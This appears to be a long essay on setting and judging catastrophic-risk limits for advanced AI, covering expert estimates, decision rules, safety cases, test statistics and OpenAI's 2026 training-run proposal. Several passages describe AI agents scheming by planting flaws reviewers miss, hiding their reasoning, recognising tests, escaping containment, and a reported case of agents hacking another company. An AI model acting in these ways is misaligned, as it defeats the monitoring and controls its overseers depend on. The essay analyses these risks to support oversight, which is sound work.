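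Individual researchers' estimates are no closer together. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, puts the risk of extinction at about 50%, and that Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates AI or slows it down. An earlier forecasting tournament produced an estimate of about 3% for extinction from AI this century, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. One person's estimate can also change a lot. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British research agency, cut his from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment (Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*).

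The survey's median is too uncertain to settle the threshold on its own. Only about 10% of the researchers invited to the 2024 survey replied, and Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that it probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies. The wording of a question can also change the answers enormously. Researchers gave 2042 as the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 when asked about automating every occupation. The definitions differ somewhat, but probably not enough to justify a gap of 56 years.

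Asking experts to confer doesn't solve the problem either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds. They judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to turn catastrophic within five years, and five of those remained above 10% even if people adopted practical safeguards. But a loss of $100 billion could count as a catastrophe, so these figures aren't comparable to a limit on the probability of extinction.

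AI models' estimates vary much less than people's. When Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 models, their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written. If they are, their agreement isn't much evidence that their estimates are right.

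### One plan, three models and a 5% limit

A company has promised not to go ahead with a plan if it has more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. Three groups of researchers study the plan. The first expects the AI's good behaviour to last as it becomes more capable, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. The second puts it at 10%. The third expects the AI to deceive its testers, and puts it at 60%.

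The obvious approach is to average the three, giving more weight to the more believable models. If the company gives them weights of 90%, 8% and 2%, the risk is

0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 10% + 0.02 × 60% = 2.9%,

and the plan passes. With equal weights, the risk is about 24% and it fails. The weights don't have to change nearly that much to reverse the result. If the company raised the weight on the third model from 2% to 6% and reduced the other two in proportion, the plan would already be over the limit.

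Equal weights are less neutral than they sound, because the result depends on how people count the models. If sixteen teams had each produced a version of the optimistic model, equal weights would bring the estimated risk down to 4.8%, even though nobody would have learned anything new about the AI.

Although the average estimate of 2.9% is below the limit, the company gives a combined weight of 10% to models in which the plan breaks the limit, so it is only 90% sure that the plan is acceptable. If it had promised to be 95% sure that the risk was below 5%, the plan would fail with the same weights. A company should therefore say whether its limit applies to its average estimate or to the risk it can rule out with a stated confidence.

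A worst-case rule uses no weights. The plan has a 60% chance of failure in the worst model, so the company rejects it. The rule works only if somebody decides which models belong on the list, because otherwise one pessimist could block any plan by adding a model in which it is certain to fail.

#### Minimax regret

Under *minimax regret*, the company works out, for each model, how much worse each option would do than the best option if that model were right. This shortfall is the option's regret, and the company picks the option whose largest regret across the models is smallest.

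To calculate this, the company needs payoffs as well as probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of 100 points and waiting means a loss of 5, from missed cures and other benefits. Assume for simplicity that waiting removes the danger completely. Launching then has an expected loss of 1, 10 or 60 points, depending on the model.

| Choice | Regret if the risk is 1% | Regret if it is 10% | Regret if it is 60% | Largest regret |
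|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 0 | 5 | 55 | 55 |
| Wait | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The company should wait. But if waiting meant a loss of 40 points, the company's largest regret would be 39 for waiting and only 20 for launching, so it should launch. The choice changes at a loss of 30.5 points, halfway between the lowest and highest estimates. The 10% model doesn't affect the choice, however good the evidence for it is.

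This rule doesn't need the weights, but it requires an estimate of the losses from waiting, in the same units as the losses from a catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* lists what that estimate would have to include for a treaty that halts progress towards superintelligence. A country that wrongly signed could lose economic, military, scientific and medical benefits and fall behind countries that ignored the treaty, while one that wrongly refused could help to cause human extinction.

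Those losses are unlikely to add up to 30 points. The 620 million people who would die during a ten-year delay are about 8% of everyone alive, and an early launch wouldn't save them all. Someone who counts extinction as worse than eight billion deaths would assign the delay even fewer points. Military defeat or a permanent dictatorship could add many points, but those depend on what other countries do, and if every country stopped, none would fall behind by stopping. Minimax regret therefore usually favours waiting in an example like this one, as long as waiting removes most of the danger.

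#### Robust satisficing

A company that uses *robust satisficing* first decides what result would be good enough, then looks for a plan that achieves it under as many plausible models as possible. Suppose it has a second, more cautious plan, whose chance of failure is 3%, 4% and 30% in the same three models. With the 90-8-2 weights, this plan's average risk is 3.6%, compared with 2.9% for the first plan. But the company prefers the second plan because it stays under 5% in two of the models, while the first does so in only one.

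Its payoffs are simpler than those for minimax regret, since the company has to know only whether each result is good enough. But there is more than one way to measure robustness. The first plan's favoured estimate is 1%, and the true probability could be nearly five times that without exceeding the limit. The second plan's is 3%, and twice that would exceed it. If we measure robustness by how many times too low an estimate can be, the first plan is more robust.

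Neither plan passes if the third model is right. Carlsmith doesn't think people should insist on safety under every possible set of facts, because that might lead them to neglect ordinary measures that would help in most cases. But he is disturbed by how many approaches to alignment seem to imply "if the problem is hard, then our plan is to die." The company could address this concern by preparing to notice if the third model is right, and to stop if it is, without having to prove it wrong.

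Since the same plan can pass or fail depending on the rule, the company should set its rule in advance, just as it should its limit.

### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A different problem arises when there is only one estimate and it is reassuringly tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such an estimate gives the chance of a disaster if the argument behind it is sound. The argument might not be sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full chance is

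P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a developer claims that its system has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument for this claim contains a serious mistake, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it does. The possibility of a mistake then adds a risk of 10% × 1%, or one in a thousand. Even if the developer lowered its own estimate to one in a billion, the total risk would still be about one in a thousand.

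A 1% chance of a serious mistake isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all examined papers as closely as the top journals do, and many flawed papers never need retracting. Mistakes can enter through the theory, the model or the calculations. Lord Kelvin badly underestimated the age of the Earth because physicists didn't yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb exploded with about two to four times the predicted force. In 1999, NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because two pieces of software used different units.

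Their main example is the worry that particle colliders might destroy the Earth. A safety argument for an American collider used about 30 steps to put one such danger below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the argument had about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. After the collider had been running for five years, researchers did find a flaw in an important part of the safety case, though the corrected risk was still minute. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one physicist spoke of a chance below 10<sup>−40</sup> that black holes from a later collider would cause a disaster, but nobody can be nearly that sure of an argument.

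The chance of disaster if the argument fails is the hard part of the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea what it is for colliders. If it were one in a million in the developer's case, instead of 10%, the correction would make almost no difference. For AI, though, a reasonable starting point is what people thought before they heard the developer's safety argument, since a worthless argument gives them no reason to change their minds. The median researcher put the chance of disaster at 10%.

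This makes a very strict limit extremely hard to meet. If regulators allowed a one in a million risk, and a failed argument meant a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of a serious mistake in the argument would have to be below one in 100,000. If the developer added a second argument, and each independently had a 1% chance of being wrong, the risk would fall from about one in 1,000 to one in 90,000. The physicists did something similar for the newer collider, with three arguments that each covered the case where the earlier ones failed. But if a developer's two arguments share an assumption that has even a 0.5% chance of being false, the risk is at least one in 2,000.

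A mistake in a middling estimate could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, as some people object, but the true risk can be only slightly lower than an estimate of one in a billion and could be far higher. The same correction lowers the estimates of people who are nearly sure of disaster. Someone who claims a 99% chance of doom, but has a 20% chance of having made a serious mistake, should lower the figure to about 81% if the risk would be 10% given such a mistake. So the formula is a reason to doubt extreme confidence of either kind, including Yudkowsky's.

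### Does precaution forbid everything?

The *precautionary principle* is the best-known rule for acting on scientifically uncertain dangers. Under the mild version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, governments shouldn't use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger version forbids anyone to do something that could cause great harm until they have shown that it is safe.

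The mild version is hard to object to, but it doesn't specify how much to do. The strong version would clearly forbid a company from building superintelligence today, but it might also forbid a government from stopping the company. A halt could prevent AI from saving lives, or leave the field to a less careful country, and nobody can show that it won't. The strong version forbids both acting and not acting when either could cause great harm.

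One reply is to leave out dangers that nobody has good reason to expect. Ord and colleagues argue that their reasoning doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, even though nobody can prove that it won't destroy the world. There is no plausible way for a pencil to do that, and not dropping it seems just as likely to be fatal, so the two worries cancel out. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that people should take even an unlikely danger seriously if it is big enough, answers a similar objection by noting that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. It also says that contested probabilities are normal in risk management. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle Challenger had no large statistical trials to cite either.

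This reply deals with the pencil example but doesn't settle the choice between a launch and a halt, because both have plausible dangers. Supporters of precaution can narrow the principle further to cover only irreversible harm. This narrower principle would usually allow a halt, because people can end it, but not a launch that might cause extinction.

Even a principle limited to irreversible harms would again forbid both options, since deaths during a delay are irreversible too. The principle gives a clear answer only if it is limited to harms that leave people unable to correct their mistakes, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. A halt that leads to thousands of deaths is terrible, but the survivors can end the halt, unless they can never remove its enforcers from power.

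The narrower principle doesn't settle what to do when a reckless rival is about to launch, because stopping then also carries some risk of extinction, and people have to compare the two risks after all. The principle is more useful against the claim that a company may go ahead because nobody has proved the danger.

### Deciding in small steps

Governments have to make some of these choices before the evidence is conclusive. The International AI Safety Report 2026, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this an "evidence dilemma". AI advances quickly, while evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may get stuck with measures that don't work if they act too early, but society may suffer serious harm while they wait for conclusive evidence.

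The dilemma is worst for decisions that are hard to change. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) argues that governments can't rely on a single forecast of progress up to 2030, and recommends controls that depend on stated conditions and that officials keep revising. An *adaptive threshold* applies this idea to a safety limit. The developer takes small, reversible steps, says in advance what would make it stop, and gets more freedom only as the evidence improves.

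Carlsmith compares AI development to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces are covered with slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a lamp that can melt the slime safely, but their torch is weak, so they can't easily see where the slime is. They need to stop until they have cleared the way ahead. The slime stands for loss of control, the lamp for progress on safety, and the torch for people's ability to judge the risk. When people are worse at judging the risk, they should take smaller steps in developing AI.

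The company with three models could start with limited trials. Suppose a trial has a 5% chance of producing an agreed warning sign if the optimistic model is right, 30% if the middle one is, and 80% if the pessimistic one is. Suppose also that the trials are independent once we know which model is right. The table shows how the average estimate of the plan's risk should change for two people who start with different weights on the models.

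| Starting weights | Before any trial | If the first trial gives a warning | After three clean trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 8% and 2% | 2.9% | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Equal | 23.7% | 44.4% | 3.9% |

At first, one of these people would approve the plan and the other would reject it. After a warning, both should reject it, and after three clean trials, both should approve it. They can disagree about the original weights as long as they agree on which trials to run, what counts as a warning sign and how likely those signs are under each model. That is still a lot to agree on, but it is easier than agreeing on the chance of extinction.

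A developer has to choose its warning signs beforehand because people can explain away almost anything afterwards. The L.A. Times reported that in the summer of 2026, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company to solve a problem. One person could see that as a flaw in a test, and another as an early sign of something much worse. A developer that had already listed unauthorised hacking as a reason to halt could stop without settling that argument.

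A good outcome can also mislead people. If the company skipped the trials and launched with a 24% risk, it would succeed about three times in four, and the people who approved the launch would look wise. After that success, someone who started with equal weights should still put the risk of a second launch at about 15%. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) argues that people should judge such decisions by the reasons the decision-makers had at the time, because outcomes are an unreliable guide to whether a decision was good.

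The company can raise the estimate at which it stops without tolerating more danger. It could keep its 5% limit but stop at an estimated 1% while its estimates are poor, and at 3% once they have proved reliable. The gap between the limit and the stopping point is a safety margin. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires a margin that allows for improvements to a model after testing, tests that miss some of its abilities, and safeguards that people get around. Developers often leave the margin out.

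The company can test its estimates by using the same methods to predict smaller, more common failures. Ord and colleagues recommend this check for disaster estimates in general. If a model of AI risk predicts about ten minor escapes from testing a year and there are fifty, nobody should trust its predictions about catastrophes. If it predicts the minor escapes accurately for several years, it deserves more trust, though perhaps not much more about systems far beyond any that people have tested.

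### A step that can't be taken back

Some researchers think the step-by-step approach is already working. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his job in AI safety because he thought present methods would be enough. He argues that progress has been so smooth, and new models cost so much to build, that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, so people can fail at alignment many times and learn from their failures.

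Researchers at the AI companies are more cautious about what can be concluded from this experience. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says that people are still working "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Amodei thinks some problems are especially likely to appear when AI systems become more powerful than humans, since they will then have many more ways to act and to hide what they do. If so, evidence from the safe steps may be least useful just before developers take a dangerous one.

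If the pessimistic model is right because the AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win, the chance that a small trial gives a warning is lower than 80%. It might be only 5%, the same as under the optimistic model. If it were also 5% under the middle model, the equal-weight estimate would stay at 24% after three clean trials. Even though the company had taken every precaution it promised, it would have learned nothing about the danger it feared.

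It may not be obvious which step is irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't get back every copy of a model whose files it has published. Other steps are reversible only in theory. If hospitals and armies come to depend on an AI over several years, each small extension may look easy to undo, even as switching the AI off becomes almost unthinkable. A developer should therefore show before each step that it could still go back, and practise doing so while little depends on the AI.

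One careful developer can't make the whole process reversible either, since a rival may ignore the same warning signs.

If people can undo a step, it makes sense to act on an average estimate and correct mistakes as they appear. An average is too weak a test for an irreversible step, because a developer could meet the limit despite a model with a 60% chance of catastrophe by giving that model little weight. The developer should have to stay below the limit in every model that the evidence hasn't made implausible, and allow for the chance that its argument is wrong. The three-model plan would fail this test until better evidence ruled out both the 10% model and the 60% model. If no safe trial can provide that evidence, taking smaller steps won't help, and developers will need some other way to learn about the system before they switch it on.

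## What evidence should be demanded, and who has to provide it?

The evidence about a superintelligence will probably still be incomplete when somebody has to decide whether to launch it. If the evidence is inconclusive, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Suppose a government tolerates at most a 1% chance of catastrophe, and the evidence shows only that a system's risk is between 0.01% and 20%. The developer can't show that the risk is below the limit, and its critics can't show that it is above. The system therefore stays off if the developer has the burden of proof, but is launched if the critics have it.

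*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) puts the burden on developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. It uses "safe enough" to mean that the risk isn't unacceptable, so someone still has to decide how much risk is unacceptable.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples of the opposite view. In 2024, Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI safety bill partly because they saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and said rules must rest on empirical evidence. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep the existing rules until people understood the marginal risk of AI compared with other computer systems.

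This view rests on a sensible principle. Free societies usually let people do things until somebody shows that they cause harm, and almost anyone can invent a frightening story about a new technology. But people often apply the principle to only one side. Lawfare was right to call the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* unproven. The claim that companies can build superintelligence safely is unproven too, and someone who points out only the first gap is holding the two claims to different standards. So are critics who demand proof from a company but accept a story about how its AI would take over.

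In their book *AI Snake Oil*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor say that estimating the probability of a disaster from human-level AI isn't meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate the estimates. If they are right, a developer can't meaningfully claim that the probability is low either. Neither side can prove its case if both are held to the same standard, so people still need some way to decide who has the burden of proof. Two reasons to give it to developers are that launching an unsafe system could be impossible to undo and that developers hold most of the evidence.

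### Evidence that only the developer can collect

Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can make the evidence harder to get. After the Bing chatbot's outbursts in 2023, for example, Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the technical and institutional choices that caused it, so outside researchers learned much less than they could have.

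A company may also have reasons not to look for dangers, or at least not to write them down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a possible design fault could later help somebody sue the company. If critics have to prove that a system is dangerous, a company that investigates its own system thoroughly may give them the evidence they need. A company that has to show its system is safe, however, weakens its own case by not investigating.

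Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that food must carry a nutrition label is process. Poor evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to introduce labels sooner. Casper and colleagues propose 15 process rules for AI, nine of which require developers only to document something, such as their risk assessments, their security or how they would shut a system down. Others would protect whistleblowers or let courts compare a developer's documents with its competitors'. In February 2025, none of the seven jurisdictions they examined gave courts that power.

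Some developers would object that the paperwork is a burden, or that it will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest companies have already promised to do much of this work. They add that if a government adopts stricter rules because of the documents, it will be acting on evidence, as the objectors asked.

Casper and colleagues are less convincing when they compare calls for evidence about AI with the tobacco industry's delaying tactics. They print unlabelled quotations from a 1965 hearing on smoking, the 2024 letter about the Californian bill and a 1990 paper against climate action, and invite readers to guess which is which. The quotations sound alike, but by 1965 researchers had followed thousands of smokers and counted how many died, so people who asked for more evidence were ignoring evidence that already existed. Nobody has comparable evidence about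 superintelligence. Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen signatories of a prominent call for evidence-based AI policy had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. Those ties are a good reason to read the article carefully, but they don't show that its argument is wrong.

The two sides are closer than the comparison suggests. The seventeen signatories asked for a high standard of evidence only before "highly committal" policies, and Casper and colleagues accept that ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. Neither point helps Yudkowsky and Soares much, since a treaty banning superintelligence is about as substantive as a rule can be. But launching a superintelligence is also highly committal, and a company that does so commits everyone. Anyone who wants strong evidence before governments agree to a ban should therefore want it before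 a launch too.

Requiring a safety case is process regulation if the developer only has to write one, but it becomes substantive regulation if a regulator can reject the case and stop the launch.

### Building a safety case

According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and makers of cars, aircraft and medical systems have since adopted them. A safety case states a claim, argues for it, supports the argument with evidence, and records the remaining doubt.

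*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* considers RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots work alongside people. RobotCorp wants an AI agent to write some of the robots' code, but the agent might be scheming. A much simplified version of RobotCorp's safety case, with invented numbers, could go like this.

RobotCorp has to begin with a claim that someone could show to be false, so "The agent is safe" is too vague. It could instead claim that "for the next six months, code written by this version of the agent will add less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that a robot seriously injures a worker", which specifies the system, the use, the period and the limit.

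RobotCorp might then argue that the agent could hurt workers only by putting a dangerous flaw in the code, that human reviewers would catch nearly all such flaws, and that a mechanical limiter would stop most of the rest from injuring anybody. Each of these smaller claims needs its own support.

The evidence supports the smaller claims. Engineers might secretly plant 200 dangerous flaws in ordinary code and find that the reviewers catch 190 of them. They might also run deliberately faulty code on a robot to test the limiter.

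RobotCorp then has to look for reasons why the argument might fail, which safety engineers call *defeaters*. The reviewers' 95% success rate applies to the flaws that engineers thought of planting, but a scheming agent would prefer flaws that reviewers miss. RobotCorp could respond by hiring attackers to invent flaws that are harder to spot, adding a safeguard, or claiming less. It should write down any remaining doubt so that whoever approves the plan knows about it. The RobotCorp trial raised three defeaters about timing alone: how long the company would take to respond after detecting a problem, whether the agent would become more capable while the claim was still in force, and what to do about code in robots already sold, since switching off the agent wouldn't remove flaws from them.

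This format helps divide the burden of proof fairly. A critic has to point out a defeater specific enough for RobotCorp to investigate, since vague unease isn't enough to stop the plan, but doesn't have to prove that the agent will injure someone. RobotCorp then has to answer the defeater, and a lack of past accidents isn't enough to get the plan approved.

### From "it didn't" to "it can't"

A developer could argue more simply that its AI can't do serious harm. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published outline of such a case for going directly from test results to the claim that an AI poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, with no argument connecting the two. The results show that the model failed at certain tasks with certain tools in a certain amount of time. To conclude that it can't carry out an attack, the developer also has to argue that the testers brought out the model's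 full ability, that their tasks covered the main ways of attacking, and that nobody will later give the model better tools. Without those steps, the results only weakly support the broader claim.

Feakins and colleagues object more generally that most of the safety cases AI researchers have proposed justify a system after it is finished, on the grounds that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour and didn't find any. In aviation, engineers argue that a plane is safe based on decisions they made throughout its design as well as test results. An AI developer's case should likewise begin before training, with decisions such as which data to use, and continue until the company retires the system.

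Explaining why an AI is safe is harder than explaining why a plane is, because developers train a model without knowing exactly how it will work internally. They can explain why they left information about pathogens out of its training data, but they can't explain its good behaviour the way an engineer can explain why a wing holds. This is a reason to trust AI safety cases less, but it doesn't justify lowering the standard for them.

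A safety case can also become what engineers call "paper safety", a document written to get approval. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worries that safety cases are bad for people's thinking and would rather developers concentrated on collecting evidence. He has a point, since a team that has to argue for its own system will naturally notice the evidence in its favour. One possible remedy is for someone else to write a *risk case*, an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. But they also say that risk cases were designed to replace safety cases, so the ministry's decision is weak evidence against using both.

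Even a good safety case is of limited use if the person who approves the launch doesn't understand it. This used to be less of a problem because a company could hardly produce a good case without employing people who understood the system. Now an AI can write a coherent case that nobody at the company has thought through. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* therefore proposes that decision-makers show they can explain the case, reason with it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether it matters. The researchers designed tests of these abilities but haven't yet tried them on real decision-makers.

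They also found that searching for simplifications was one of the most useful additions to ordinary practice. Every safety case contains simplifications that aren't strictly true, such as the assumption that two reviewers make independent mistakes, and the company has to check that each is true enough for the decision. RobotCorp knows its robots, but it can't do all of this alone because only the AI's developer knows how the agent was trained. The researchers say that developers don't currently give their customers a safety case for the model.

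### Three million clean tests

Test results are the most common evidence in these cases, and some simple statistics show how little a clean record can prove. If a system fails with probability p each time, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the failure rate at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

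(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 1%. To lower that bound to one in a million, they need about three million clean trials, or about 4.7 million trials in total if one of them fails. Small numbers of successes prove very little. Casper and colleagues mention that the space shuttle Challenger had nine successful launches before it exploded on its tenth. At the same confidence level, nine clean launches are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

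An AI company could run three million trials. If each took ten minutes, they would take 57 years one after another, but a thousand copies of the model could finish them in three weeks. A failure rate of one in a million may still be too high. A model that people use 100 million times a day could fail 100 times a day without exceeding that rate.

The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios and produce 10,000 slightly different versions of each. If the model behaves the same way in every version of a scenario, they have effectively run only 300 trials, and the bound is 1%.

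The most serious problem is that the bound applies only to conditions like those in the tests. Suppose one real use in 100,000 gives the model a genuine chance to escape its developer's control, and the model takes that chance every time. The tests contain no such chances, because giving a model one would be too dangerous. The model will pass all three million trials, and the developer will report a failure rate below one in a million, when the true rate is ten times that and every failure is an escape. More tests of the same kind would make the developer more confident but provide no evidence about escapes. Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested.

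Large numbers of tests are good evidence about frequent, ordinary failures, because developers can sample the conditions that users will create. For a first critical try, a developer needs a separate argument that its tests resemble the real conditions, which no number of tests can provide.

### Could anyone prove that an AI is safe?

A mathematical proof could cover cases that nobody has tested. In 2024, Dalrymple, Russell, Bengio and others proposed a programme for obtaining such proofs, called *guaranteed safe AI*. Researchers would write a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the AI's actions affect the world, and a *safety specification* that defines which effects are unacceptable. A *verifier* would then produce a proof, which others could check, that the AI meets the specification if the world model is correct. The proof might rule out unacceptable effects or put a limit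 on their probability.

For one of RobotCorp's mechanical arms, the world model might describe the motors, the load and how a nearby worker could move. The specification might forbid the arm from hitting anyone with more than a certain force. The verifier would have to cover every command the AI could send, including ones no tester would think of, which would be far better than running three million tests.

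But the world model may be wrong. If RobotCorp's model doesn't include clothing, the arm could catch a worker's sleeve and injure her without hitting her. The proof would still be valid, because it applies only to the world as modeled. As with any argument that a risk is very small, a mistake in the proof's assumptions may be much more likely than the disaster it is meant to rule out.

Defenders can answer that the world model doesn't have to be exact, because it can allow for a wide range of conditions and a monitor can stop the arm when something happens outside them. People can also read the assumptions of a proof and argue about them, which they can't easily do with the inside of a neural network. These are good answers for a mechanical arm, which is usually safe when it stops, but they are much weaker for a superintelligence that advises governments. Its world model would have to predict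 how people respond to what it tells them, and its specification would have to define harmful influence. A monitor might notice that people were behaving unexpectedly only after the harm was done.

Progress since 2024 has mostly come in much simpler settings. The 2025 work on provably corrigible agents, for example, gives its guarantee in an adapted version of the off-switch game. AIs that are good at mathematics could make verification much easier, but even a flawless proof wouldn't reveal what the world model leaves out. Dalrymple has sharply cut his estimate of the risk, even assuming no further progress on alignment, which suggests he doesn't think survival depends on completing the programme.

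It is reasonable to demand proofs for simple parts of a system whose job people can define precisely, such as the software that limits which files an AI can open. Demanding proof that a whole superintelligence is safe would, for now, amount to a ban with no end date. People could argue for that ban, but they should call it a ban, because a developer couldn't meet the demand by being more careful.

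### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

A safety case for release may come too late. OpenAI's agents were still running inside the company when they did their hacking in the summer of 2026, so no release decision would have stopped it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding".

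On 28 September, OpenAI turned this into a general proposal. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that "an aspirational north star" and admits that unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes it hard to be as rigorous about AI as about aviation or nuclear power.

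OpenAI wants the documents to cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* gives the main recommendations. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating, and stop a run if the model recognises tests more often than a preset limit. Automated graders shouldn't be given the model's written reasoning, because rewarding a model for its reasoning may teach it to hide what it is thinking. Teams should attack their own *sandboxes*, the closed environments in which models train, and keep tamper-proof records of what the agents do.

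OpenAI also proposes rules for the people in charge, which 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague from outside the training team must look for holes in the safety case and write a dissent that includes a separate risk assessment, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training pauses automatically. If somebody finds a new problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a security flaw, the company must start its plan for pausing every affected run.

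The required dissent answers Greenblatt's worry well, since at least one person has the job of arguing against the run. The plan to pause is just as important, because it means the safety case can expire. But the proposal covers only reinforcement learning, so a company could follow all of it and still need another argument before using the model internally or releasing it.

The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the list but doesn't think that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. He also distrusts listing particular risks and dealing with each. His criticism fits the RobotCorp example, because a company can install good sandboxes, alert monitors and careful graders without knowing how much risk is left. To turn these safeguards into a safety case, the company has to state a limit on the risk and explain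 why the safeguards, with whatever weaknesses they share, keep the risk below it.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said in November that the company can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so it relies on containment. That makes the claim for a training run easier to support, since the company has to show only that the model can't get out, whatever its goals. Even this is difficult to show. OpenAI resumed its most advanced training on 1 October, with no internet access and extra safeguards. Singh's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that three weeks later two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems. Someone then has to judge whether such a flaw invalidates the safety case, and a company in a race has a strong reason to decide that it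 doesn't.

Outsiders can correct for that only if they see enough. In November, OpenAI agreed to let four organisations assess its work alongside its own safety cases. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, one of them, Apollo Research, will test the claims that training didn't encourage models to subvert their developers' controls, that strong tests don't provoke them to try, that they haven't tried during internal use, and that people could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. The last claim supports the third, because a record without attempts is reassuring only if somebody would have noticed them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has tried. If monitors would catch 90% of such models, a clean record cuts the chance to about 1%, but if they would catch only 20%, it stays above 8%.

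Apollo will publish its conclusions, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential details but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi thinks the arrangement is valuable but falls short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI has accepted the burden of arguing that its training runs are safe, but it still has a large say in what the people checking that argument can see and publish.

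## What standards do developers and governments apply now?

OpenAI's plan for training runs is still a proposal. The main public standards now in use in AI are the companies' own safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* graded twelve companies' frameworks as of late 2025. None of the companies had said what probability of a given harm it would accept.

### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind promise

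OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research, with two capability thresholds for each. A model is "High" if it significantly increases an existing danger, for instance by helping someone with basic technical training make a known biological weapon. It is "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger, for instance by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a High model, and it requires safeguards for a Critical model even during development.

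OpenAI is sometimes quite precise about capabilities. It treats a model as Critical if, among other possible signs, the model lets the company make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 (four weeks instead of 20, for example) and sustain that pace for several months. Nobody could confirm this until the acceleration had lasted for months, so OpenAI also counts a superhuman research agent as an earlier sign.

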